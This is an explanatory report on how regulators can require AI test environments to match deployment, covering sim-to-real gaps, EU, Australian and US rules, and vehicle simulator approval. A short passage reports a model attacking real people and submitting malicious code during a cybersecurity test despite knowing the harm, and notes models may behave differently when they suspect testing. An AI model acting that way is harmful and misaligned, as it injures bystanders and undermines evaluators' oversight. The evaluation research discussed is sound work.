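# How regulators can specify adequate fidelity for pre-deployment AI test environments

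## What does it mean for a test environment to be close enough to deployment?

Before an AI system goes into use, its developer or an outside evaluator usually tests it in a setting that imitates the real one. A customer-service chatbot answers imitation customers, for example, and a coding agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files) works on a copy of a company's software. Testing this way costs less than testing in real use, rarely hurts anyone, and can be repeated thousands of times. But the test setting never matches the real one exactly, so anyone who relies on the result has to decide how much difference is tolerable.

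When wider use of an AI system depends on passing a test, a regulator has to decide whether the test environment is close enough to deployment. Regulators of cars, aircraft, medical devices and banks already make this kind of decision about simulators and statistical models. It is harder for AI agents because they respond to what users write, what their tools return and sometimes signs that the setting is artificial.

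### The basic terms

An invented example helps define the terms. A retailer runs an AI agent for customer service that can change customers' accounts and issue refunds. A clerk currently approves each action before it takes effect, and the retailer now asks its regulator to let the agent act without this approval.

*Deployment* means the real use that a test stands in for. A description of it has to cover who uses the system, for what, and with which tools and permissions; "customer service" is too vague to test against. The retailer might also declare limits, such as serving only logged-in customers and refunding no more than £200. The declared range of conditions is the *operating envelope*, known in vehicle law as the operational design domain. The *test environment* is everything the agent encounters during a test: the messages, the people or programs playing customers, the tools, the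 data, the permissions and safeguards, and whatever the testers tell it about the consequences of its actions.

The *next stage* is the wider use that a passed test permits. A developer might go from use by its own staff to a limited pilot, then to general release. A test licenses the next stage if its result gives good enough reason to take that step. The American military also works in stages. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes contractor, developmental and operational testing. Different organisations run these tests with different aims and at different levels of "operational fidelity", meaning how accurately a test captures the system and its surroundings. Seif and colleagues expect testers to need help combining the evidence.

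A later stage of testing does not automatically give better evidence. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out six stages, from a fixed benchmark to monitoring after release, and argues that each drops a different simplifying assumption, so none can substitute for another. The retailer's pilot, for example, has real customers, but the clerk has been stopping some of the agent's mistakes. To learn much about how the agent would perform without a clerk, a regulator would have to count all the changes the agent proposed, including those the clerk refused.

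*Fidelity* is how closely the test environment reproduces the features of deployment that affect the behaviour being evaluated. Some features, such as the colour of the chat window, are almost certainly irrelevant. A test can run smoothly and still lack fidelity. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point about simulators whose interfaces or user habits differ from the real ones. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) conjectures that unrealistic scenarios explain at least part of why systems often do worse in deployment than in testing.

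*Validation* means checking a simulation against data from the real thing. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it as finding how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The data or knowledge the model is compared with is the "referent", and the range of inputs over which the two agree well is the "domain of validation". The simulation may still produce results outside that range, but nobody has checked them against the referent. NASA defines *credibility* as the quality that elicits trust in a simulation's results. A regulator also needs that trust to be justified, both by validation and by how the developer built and ran the simulation.

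### What can differ between the two

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from robotics. It defines the gap for a given agent as its score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality, and traces the gap to four sources: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds, and what counts as success. For a regulator, it is more practical to examine an agent's environment one piece at a time.

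Incoming requests are the easiest part of a test environment to get wrong without noticing. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from a study of tool calls in several languages. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate of GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. Both models date from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the change in ranking is still instructive. A retailer that tested only in English would have chosen Qwen3-Next-80B, which was the worse model for its Chinese-speaking customers.

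Fidelity also depends on how simulated users behave after their first message. Real customers lose patience, change their minds and occasionally lie about a parcel. A language model playing a customer may do none of this, or do it the same way every time.

Tools and stored data are the hardest parts of deployment to reproduce. Real services time out, return incomplete answers or change between calls. Many tests use a *simulated tool*, a program (often another language model) that answers the agent's calls in place of the real service. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks the options from lowest to highest: recorded logs with no live agent, tools imitated by a language model, structured tools in an isolated setting, real tools inside a sealed container, and live websites and services. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*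 (2026) calls tool use the hardest case for replaying past conversations, because the tester may have to reconstruct outside data that has since changed.

Permissions and safeguards also differ between testing and deployment, sometimes on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. For that investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to see everything the models might do. This suited their question, but a test of how often customers of the filtered product will meet the same behaviour would need the filters on.

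The same investigation is also relevant to the length of the interaction. Järviniemi and colleagues let Mythos 5 resume the long task in which it had been about to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project, and separately asked it direct questions about the situation. It often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. A short questionnaire would therefore have been a poor substitute for the long task.

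The last factor is the consequences the model believes its actions have. During the original incident, Mythos 5 described the stranger as a simulated "persona". To test whether the model would behave better with evidence that the person was real, Järviniemi and colleagues made up to 16 edits adding such evidence to the model's summary of its own earlier work. The attacks continued in every sample they observed. Only an added section with an explicit order not to attack made a large difference, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. For this model on this task, the apparent stakes mattered less than one would hope. This may not hold for other models, so testers still have to record what the model could infer about the stakes.

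*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that every test result come with a statement of how closely the setting matched deployment in its tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population, along with any known differences. A disclosure rule could start from this list. The paper also notes that tests inside a bank's own systems have the highest fidelity but make it hard to compare banks, while a standard test environment allows the comparison but leaves it unclear how well the results carry over to deployment.

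### Looking alike and predicting alike

Listing the differences between a test environment and deployment does not show whether those differences matter. A regulator needs the two environments to produce the same results, rather than to look alike. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) states that scenarios should be realistic enough that behaviour in them indicates behaviour in similar deployment situations.

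The clearest evidence that a realistic-looking simulator can predict poorly comes from robotics. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory in three dimensions, loaded the scan into a photorealistic simulator, and ran nine navigation programs both there and on a real robot. With the simulator set up as in a public competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, too weak to be much use for prediction. The problem was how the simulator handled collisions, not how it looked. It let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and the programs had learned to cut corners by sliding, whereas the real robot stopped. A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. Kadian and colleagues concluded that people should judge simulators mainly by how well they predict real results, and only secondarily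 by how real they look.

Systems that do better in a mismatched simulator can even tend to do worse in reality. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between scores on one standard set of simulated tasks and performance on real robots. The correlation was 0.895 for a simulation built to mirror the real set-up.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot-control models in three simulators and on real hardware, and found that visual and physical realism did help. In the best simulator, the models also failed as they did on real hardware, with unfamiliar objects hurting performance most. Another simulator ranked the models exactly as the real tests did when the wording of instructions changed, but showed no rank correlation with those tests when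 the lighting or image quality changed. These figures are rough, since the study used only five models and five real runs per condition, but they suggest that a simulator can be adequate for testing some changes and inadequate for others.

A crude environment can be good enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays old conversations and regenerates a single reply in each. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

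### Close enough for which decision?

Simulation engineers have long held that a model is valid only for a purpose. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) calls for a separate judgement of validity for each question the model is meant to answer. The user should set the acceptable range of accuracy before building starts or very soon after. The model should be only as accurate as its purpose requires, because the cost of validation rises faster and faster as the required confidence increases. Sargent also concedes that how to find the minimum accuracy "has received little attention", although regulators have to specify that minimum.

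Whether a test environment is close enough to deployment depends on what it is used to decide. Suppose the retailer's test environment halves the rate of every kind of mistake. The firm can still use it to find out which of two versions of the agent makes fewer mistakes, because halving both rates leaves their order unchanged. But if the regulator uses it to check whether the rate is below a fixed limit, an agent could pass even though its real rate is nearly twice that limit.

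Singh and colleagues turn the principle that "fidelity is always fidelity to a claim" into a grading rule. An evaluator lists the properties a test must have to support a claim, grades each as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and gives the claim the lowest of those grades. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that does well in two well-known test environments with imitation websites and tools, grading the claim that it can safely act on people's real accounts. The logs are excellent and the runs are repeatable, but nothing in the environments has real consequences, so the claim's grade is "absent". The tests still support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with imitation tools.

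There are objections to such a strict rule. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on simulation credibility considered merging the grades but kept them separate. The verdict also depends heavily on who lists the necessary properties. An industry standard can settle most of the list where one exists, but none yet applies to agents that use tools, so two honest assessors might reach different verdicts. Still, the rule prevents a firm from trying to make up for a missing safeguard by adding 100,000 more easy conversations.

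### Two ways for a test to mislead

A test environment can miss failures that occur in deployment. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call this a "false clearance" and measure its risk as the share of simulator passes that fail in the real setting. In their tests with smart-home lights, the simulator cleared all 240 trials, but a camera in the room caught 42 failures (17.5%), each lasting less than a second. Typically, the agent had told a lamp to switch off and checked a moment later, when it was still on. A check after the lights had settled would have missed all 42, so whether they count as failures depends on what the user needed and when. Zhan and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts: clear, escalate when real failures turn up behind simulated passes, and abstain when the evidence is not fit to decide.

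The opposite error is a failure that appears in the test but would not occur in deployment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for tests in which a language model imitates the tools. At the retailer, a simulated database might accept a change to a nonexistent account number, and the tester would record a wrongful change that the real database would have refused.

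Cruder tests can make a model look safer than it is. The same paper finds that benchmarks higher on its ladder consistently record more unsafe behaviour than lower ones that test similar risks, which suggests that crude environments often miss failures. A model's beliefs about its environment can also skew results in either direction. It may misbehave more than it would in deployment if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, and it may behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

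A false clearance harms customers, who had no say in the test, while a false alarm wastes the firm's time and keeps a useful service from the public. The two errors can also cancel out in the overall failure rate. If half the failures in a test are artefacts and the test has missed an equal number of real ones, the rate will be right by accident and the firm will fix the wrong things.

### Four in 100,000

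The retailer's regulator has set a limit of 10 wrongful account changes per 100,000 conversations. The firm ran 200,000 simulated conversations without the clerk and found 8 wrongful changes, a rate of 4 per 100,000.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the conversations were independent, a standard 95% interval for the rate in the test runs from about 1.7 to 7.9 per 100,000, which is still under the limit. But that interval applies only to the simulated conversations. The *error factor* is how many times larger or smaller the rate in deployment is than the rate the test predicted. Here, the agent would reach the limit if the deployment rate were higher by an error factor of 2.5. Customers who write in another language, a database that responds late, or two relatives with the same name at the same address might be enough to cause that. Running another 200,000 conversations in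 the same environment would narrow the interval but would not show the effect of any of these conditions. The regulator therefore needs to know more about the test before comparing the measured rate of 4 per 100,000 with the limit of 10.

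## What do current AI rules say about the realism of tests?

The retailer's regulator could set three kinds of rule for the firm's test environment. A disclosure rule would require the firm to list the differences between the test and real use, such as a simulated database that never responds late. A matching rule would require it to remove the important differences, for example by giving the agent the same tools and permissions in the test as it will have with customers. A tolerance rule would set a limit, such as an error factor of no more than 2, and require the firm to show that its test stays within it.

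Disclosure and matching rules for AI exist, but most are voluntary or not yet in force. As of December 2026, none of the laws, codes, standards and proposals discussed below contains a tolerance rule.

### Disclosing the differences

The most specific disclosure rule is in the Australian government's technical standard for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* advises agencies that test in a virtual environment to document the environment's assumptions and its "correlations with the real world". It also advises them to record how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases.

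The advice is only an explanatory note to a criterion that agencies "should" meet, and the Digital Transformation Agency treats such notes as guidance unless it specifies otherwise. It also sets no minimum correlation. The robot simulator that Kadian and colleagues first tried, whose results had a correlation of only 0.18 with real ones, would comply if the agency recorded that figure. Still, this disclosure would be more useful than what most disclosure rules produce, because anyone who read the figure would know not to rely on the simulator.

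American state laws require developers to publish more but are less specific about the test. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act (2025) is similar. Neither law specifies how closely a test environment should match deployment, so a developer could publish accurate results from a test that did not resemble real use.

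NIST, the US government's standards institute, combines disclosure with matching in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Measure 2.3 calls for organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and the accompanying playbook suggests documenting the differences. The framework has no scale for measuring similarity. Both it and NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) are voluntary.

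### Matching the expected use

One way to match deployment is to test the system where people will use it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, the introduction to the testing part of the Australian standard, notes that an agency may need to integrate a system it has bought into its own environment before formal testing. That phase determines whether the system goes into use. The agency would then test with its own data and services instead of the vendor's imitations of them.

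In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on AI agents. Agencies must now evaluate how an agent interacts with its tools, its memory and its environment. The Digital Transformation Agency defines the environment to include systems, data sources, infrastructure and governance constraints. But the addendum does not specify whether tests must use the real tools. One of its checks is that tools return consistent responses. A simulated tool that gave the same answer every time would do very well on this check, even if the real service were erratic.

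The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a matching rule that will bind private firms. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are either for uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, or in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

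The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, so a firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a better example. Under *Article 10* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the firm's test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the program's purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. If the firm tested the program on applications to banks in Paris and now wants to sell it to hospitals in rural Poland, the data no longer fit the setting, and the firm would need to identify the gap and work out how to fill it.

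For a program that only screens applications, a rule about test data covers most of what matters, because the test consists of little more than applications. The rule covers much less if the program is an agent that also writes to applicants and books their interviews. A lawyer could argue that messages from simulated applicants are test data, but it is harder to argue the same about a calendar service that times out or a permission to delete other people's appointments.

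The Act also gives no number for "sufficiently", so it matters who interprets the word. Among the listed uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. The firm with the applicant-ranking program would therefore judge its own test data, at least until a public authority looked into it. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council mentioned agents only in a list of technology codes, which assessment bodies use to state which systems they are applying to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI".

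### General-purpose models and the EU's code

A separate set of EU rules covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means.

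The code covers the test environment in more detail than the Act does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's appendix on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Developers' methods must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's "expected use context". Examples include adjusting the model's tools, its computing time and its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks.

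This rule suits agents better than the other matching rules here because it covers tools and software as well as data. If a developer expects customers to run its model as a coding agent, asking the model questions in a chat window would be unlikely to satisfy the rule.

But the appendix has two aims that can require different tests. To match a determined criminal, testers might retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then give it several attempts at each task. The Future of Life Institute notes such results in developers' tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. To estimate how often ordinary customers will meet harmful behaviour, testers would instead leave the model as it is sold and count every attempt. A developer that does the first test well may still not know what the second would show.

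The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), also requires developers to update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include giving the model additional tools and developments that undermine the "external validity" of the evaluations, meaning how well their results hold outside the test. If the developer is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

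If a developer tested its model without web access and then decided to add it, the code would require it to consider whether the old results still supported its case, rather than simply cite them for the new version. How much change counts as "material" is again a matter of judgement, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives regulators a way to check that judgement. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and of how the model is built into AI systems, and give them on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Officials could then compare the tests with the model's actual uses.

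### Testing in real use

A provider can avoid many of the problems of simulated tests by testing a high-risk system on real people under real conditions. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* allows this but does not require it, so the firm with the applicant-ranking program could sell it after testing it only on stored applications.

A firm that chooses real-world testing needs a plan covering the methods, places, people and period involved. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, it submits the plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved where national law allows that. The test can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority.

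Results from such a test are realistic only under the conditions set in the plan. A test at three Paris hospitals from January to June would show how the program ranks applicants at those hospitals in those months. It would show little about how the program would handle a rush of graduate applications in September, or how it would rank applicants at hospitals in Poland.

The conditions on these tests are mainly meant to protect the people involved. The European Commission's *Recital 141* lists informed consent, additional safeguards for vulnerable groups, and the ability to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These protections are justified, but they can make a test less like deployment. Applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and a recruiter who knows the ranking is experimental may check it more carefully than usual. The legislators addressed an extreme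 case of this in law enforcement, where testers may proceed without consent if seeking it would prevent the test.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended real-world testing, which had been open only to the listed uses, to products such as medical devices. Member states may also allow it for AI in vehicles, aircraft and certain other products if they first adopt a framework for such tests.

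Another route is a *regulatory sandbox*, which is a supervised programme, not a piece of software. A firm develops and tests its system for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with a public authority. The plan may include real-world testing. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, on its own or jointly with other countries.

The Act does not specify how closely a sandbox's test environment must resemble deployment, so this depends on what the firm and the authority agree. An authority could use the plan to require that a simulated calendar fail as often as the real one, or that the firm compare its simulated results with real ones. The Commission must also adopt common rules on how sandboxes operate, which could include a general requirement of this kind.

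### Why none of these is a tolerance rule

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. These thresholds apply to how well the system does in the test, so they don't set a tolerance for the gap between test results and real-world results. The retailer's limit on wrongful account changes is one such threshold. Its agent would pass, and the threshold requirement would not make the firm find out whether the rate is higher with real customers. Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after release, so the firm might eventually discover a large gap, but only after customers had been harmed.

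A tolerance could still enter EU law through harmonised standards, which turn a law's general terms into detailed technical requirements. A firm that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The amending regulation requires the Commission to request such standards "without undue delay".

The proposals from late 2026 focus on who should test and what governments may do with the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier developers that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. None of these sets a standard for how realistic tests must be. Such a standard would be more valuable if governments could block training, because an unrealistic test could then stop a harmless project or let a dangerous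 one continue.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is vaguer. According to The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common risk limits. A signatory could keep that promise even if the outside test were poor.

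### Is it too early to set a number?

Regulators have good reasons to leave the law open for now. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes the Act's codes, sandboxes and real-world tests as instruments of "regulatory learning", which regulators use to find out what works as well as to enforce the rules. Setting a numerical fidelity threshold too early could hinder this learning. Developers would build their simulators to meet the threshold, and one chosen for chatbots might make no sense for agents a year later.

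A single number is also unlikely to work. In the robotics comparison described earlier, a simulator ranked models correctly when the wording of instructions changed but not when the lighting did. A regulator would need separate tolerances for different behaviours and uses, and nobody has done the studies needed to set most of them. The European Parliament and Council favoured similar flexibility when they dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring systems after release, so that providers could tailor the monitoring to their own organisations.

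However, the EU's experience suggests that vague requirements do little to help firms. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement partly to the late arrival of technical standards, which had made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". Vague terms also let a firm that wants to pass interpret them first. The applicant-ranking firm has an incentive to judge its Paris data sufficiently representative, and could do so without being dishonest.

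The argument from regulatory learning also depends on firms recording what their tests predicted and what happened afterwards, because regulators can't otherwise learn how far tests are from reality. None of the binding rules above clearly requires firms to report how the two compare. The Australian note about correlations comes closest, but it is optional. If this continues, by 2028 regulators could have more experience of running the rules but hardly any more evidence about where to set a tolerance.

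The science is probably too young to set a general tolerance for the gap between predicted and observed rates. A regulator could still require firms to report both rates now, and set limits for particular uses once it had enough pairs to compare. The retailer would report the 4 wrongful changes per 100,000 conversations from its simulation next to the rate from its supervised pilot, which would include the changes that the clerk refused.

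## How do vehicle regulators decide that a simulator can be trusted?

The existing law closest to a fidelity standard for AI covers driverless vehicles. In the EU, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the authority must check for vehicles that drive themselves. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves.

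Manufacturers of these vehicles depend on simulators. MEMA (2026), a trade association for American vehicle suppliers, points out that the range of traffic situations is too large and varied to cover with physical testing alone. The Commission therefore set out when an authority may rely on a simulator in Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III.

Part 4 names five properties of a simulation. *Capability* is what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it. *Accuracy* is how well it reproduces real data. *Correctness* is how sound its data and algorithms are. *Usability* is how much training and experience its users need. *Fitness for purpose* is how well it suits the vehicle's operating envelope and the assessment. Only accuracy is fidelity in the narrow sense. The other four matter because even an accurate simulator gives poor evidence if an untrained engineer runs it in conditions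 nobody has checked.

### What goes into the simulation handbook

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a shuttle that will carry visitors around a hospital site at up to 30 km/h, and has used a simulator to check whether the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians. The manufacturer has to justify relying on the simulator in what the European Commission calls a "simulation handbook".

The handbook covers how the manufacturer manages the simulator. The manufacturer must store every version that produced data for the approval, describe what changed between versions, and link each result to the version that produced it. Without these records, nobody could tell whether the shuttle passed in the simulator the engineers had checked or in a version they altered afterward.

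The manufacturer must also explain why it has confidence in the team that validates the simulator and the team that then uses it to test the vehicle. One sentence about who judges the teams' competence is ambiguous. Read literally, it stops the authority from adopting the manufacturer's judgement in place of its own, but the drafters may have meant that the authority cannot overrule the manufacturer.

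The manufacturer next establishes the data's "pedigree" by documenting the data it used for validation, showing that they cover everything the simulator is supposed to imitate, and explaining how it adjusted the simulator to fit them. If the shuttle's engineers had measured its braking only on dry asphalt in July, this part of the handbook should show that. If the simulator involves chance, the manufacturer has to report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

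The manufacturer then states its assumptions, the limits that follow from them and the level of fidelity the simulator needs. It lists the scenarios it used for validation and the range of conditions in each. The Commission also expects these scenarios to be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. This is demanding, since those other scenarios are outside what NASA calls the domain of validation.

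How closely the authority examines each part of the simulator depends on how badly people could be hurt if that part were wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. Some parts need the full assessment, some need it only if the assessor decides so, and some don't need it at all. For example, a model of how the shuttle's cameras detect pedestrians would need the full assessment, but a model of the cabin's air conditioning probably wouldn't.

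*Verification* checks whether the program does what its designers intended, whether or not their design matches reality. The manufacturer looks for coding errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches for combinations of inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically.

It also has to carry out a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most. For the shuttle, friction is one of those inputs. Once the brakes are fully on, the stopping distance is roughly *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) and a friction of 0.5, the shuttle stops in 7.1 metres. If friction falls to 0.4, it needs 8.8 metres, so the engineers should measure friction carefully. A similar analysis might have exposed the fault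 in the robot simulator described earlier, which made poor predictions because it let robots slide along walls.

To validate a simulator, the manufacturer chooses which results to compare with the real world, such as the share of pedestrians detected or the moment the brakes come on, and a statistical measure of how well they agree. It can validate the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, or the whole system together. The Commission requires "one or more" of these, so a manufacturer could validate each part without testing how they work together, if the authority accepted this.

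Last, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, settings and structure, and how much it could change the results. If friction on the hospital's roads could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the simulator should give a stopping distance of 5.9 to 8.8 metres instead of a single figure of 7.1. The manufacturer should also try to separate uncertainty it could reduce by learning more, such as the friction of a particular road, from variation that will always remain. It has to add larger safety margins when the uncertainty is greater.

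### Who sets the tolerance?

Part 4 lets the manufacturer choose how closely simulated and real results must agree, but the manufacturer has to justify that tolerance as "acceptable for the test objective". The authority must review the documents, and it may run physical tests to check the simulator for itself.

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer proposes that simulated and real stopping distances on the same surface may differ by up to half a metre. In one simulated test, a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, and even on the slipperiest road the shuttle stops with 1.2 metres to spare. An error of half a metre would not change that result. If the pedestrian is 9 metres ahead, the shuttle has only 0.2 metres to spare, and the same error could mean a collision. The manufacturer could therefore use the simulator for pedestrians at least 9.3 metres away, but would need other evidence, such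 as track tests, for anyone closer.

The assessment produces a range of this kind, which the European Commission calls the "envelope in which the virtual tool can be used".

This is much closer to a tolerance rule than the AI rules in the previous section are. The manufacturer must have a tolerance and show that its simulator stays within it, but the law doesn't specify the number. This lets the manufacturer fit the tolerance to the decision, as Sargent recommended. The drawback is that a firm seeking approval also proposes the standard for its own evidence.

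Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines its threshold when it analyses the simulator, before validation, which should prevent it from picking a number that its results already meet. However, Part 4 doesn't require it to submit the number to the authority in advance. Under Part 4, authorities must also compare the quality a simulator has achieved with the quality "required", but Part 4 doesn't specify what that is, so two authorities could reasonably accept different tolerances for the same shuttle. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the assessment, but the regulation contains no common number.

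### Why the vehicle still has to drive

An authority cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone, however good the simulator is. Under point 8 of Part 3, it must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any outside the vehicle's operating envelope. The tests include staying in lane for at least five minutes and avoiding a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curve and other conditions, and can add scenarios. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by preparing its vehicle for a few known settings.

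The European Commission has similar rules for test tracks. Surface friction, for example, must correspond to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Dummy pedestrians must have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors. If engineers alter the driving system to make a test possible, they must ensure that the change does not affect the result, and they must document the evidence.

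The EU scheme that has let these vehicles onto the market since 2022 also caps registrations at 1,500 vehicles of one type per manufacturer per year. If an authority trusts a poor simulator, the cap limits how many people are exposed to the mistake.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (3 March 2026) prepares for the end of this cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The amendment revises some definitions and the rules on manufacturers' arrangements with other firms, and adds an annex of requirements for valet parking. It leaves Part 4 unchanged, so manufacturers still propose the tolerance for their simulators.

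For valet parking, however, the approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for the car's behaviour. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. An authority can list most of what might go wrong with slow cars in car parks, but doing so would be much harder for a vehicle that drives across a city. If AI regulators want to set firm limits, a narrow use is probably the best place to begin.

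### The United Nations rules of June 2026

At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two texts on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, and most press reports describe the texts as adopted, but neither was binding on manufacturers when the forum voted.

The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to begin its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so writes to the forum to explain why. American manufacturers would have to comply only if NHTSA wrote the requirements into a domestic rule.

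UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will be adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A member that objects will not have to apply the regulation even if it passes.

UN News (2026) reports that the UN texts require manufacturers to ensure that all their test environments, not only virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. For example, 10,000 kilometres of daytime driving on real roads would be little evidence of how the hospital shuttle handles an unlit car park in the rain. Under No. 185, assessors also check that the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the operating envelope, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix,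 which sells testing software.

The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with setting a single performance limit. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

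This makes the method easy to adapt to different vehicles, such as shuttles and lorries, and regulators have also used it for cars that still need a driver. A UN regulation on driver assistance, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, has an annex of credibility principles for virtual testing like those in Part 4. But because the method is general enough to fit every system, an assessor cannot use it alone to decide when to refuse one.

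### Checking the manufacturer's tests

Under the UN texts, an assessor can run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's evidence. How these tests should work was still in dispute in summer 2026, when experts were drafting guidance on interpreting the rules.

Under one proposal, the assessor would choose tests based on the system, its operating envelope and the claims in the safety case, and could test inside the envelope, at its edge or beyond it. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal, the assessor could also test virtually, within the scope of the simulator. Virtual testing saves money but could weaken the check. If the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator and it overestimated friction, the assessor would get the same wrong stopping distance as the manufacturer.

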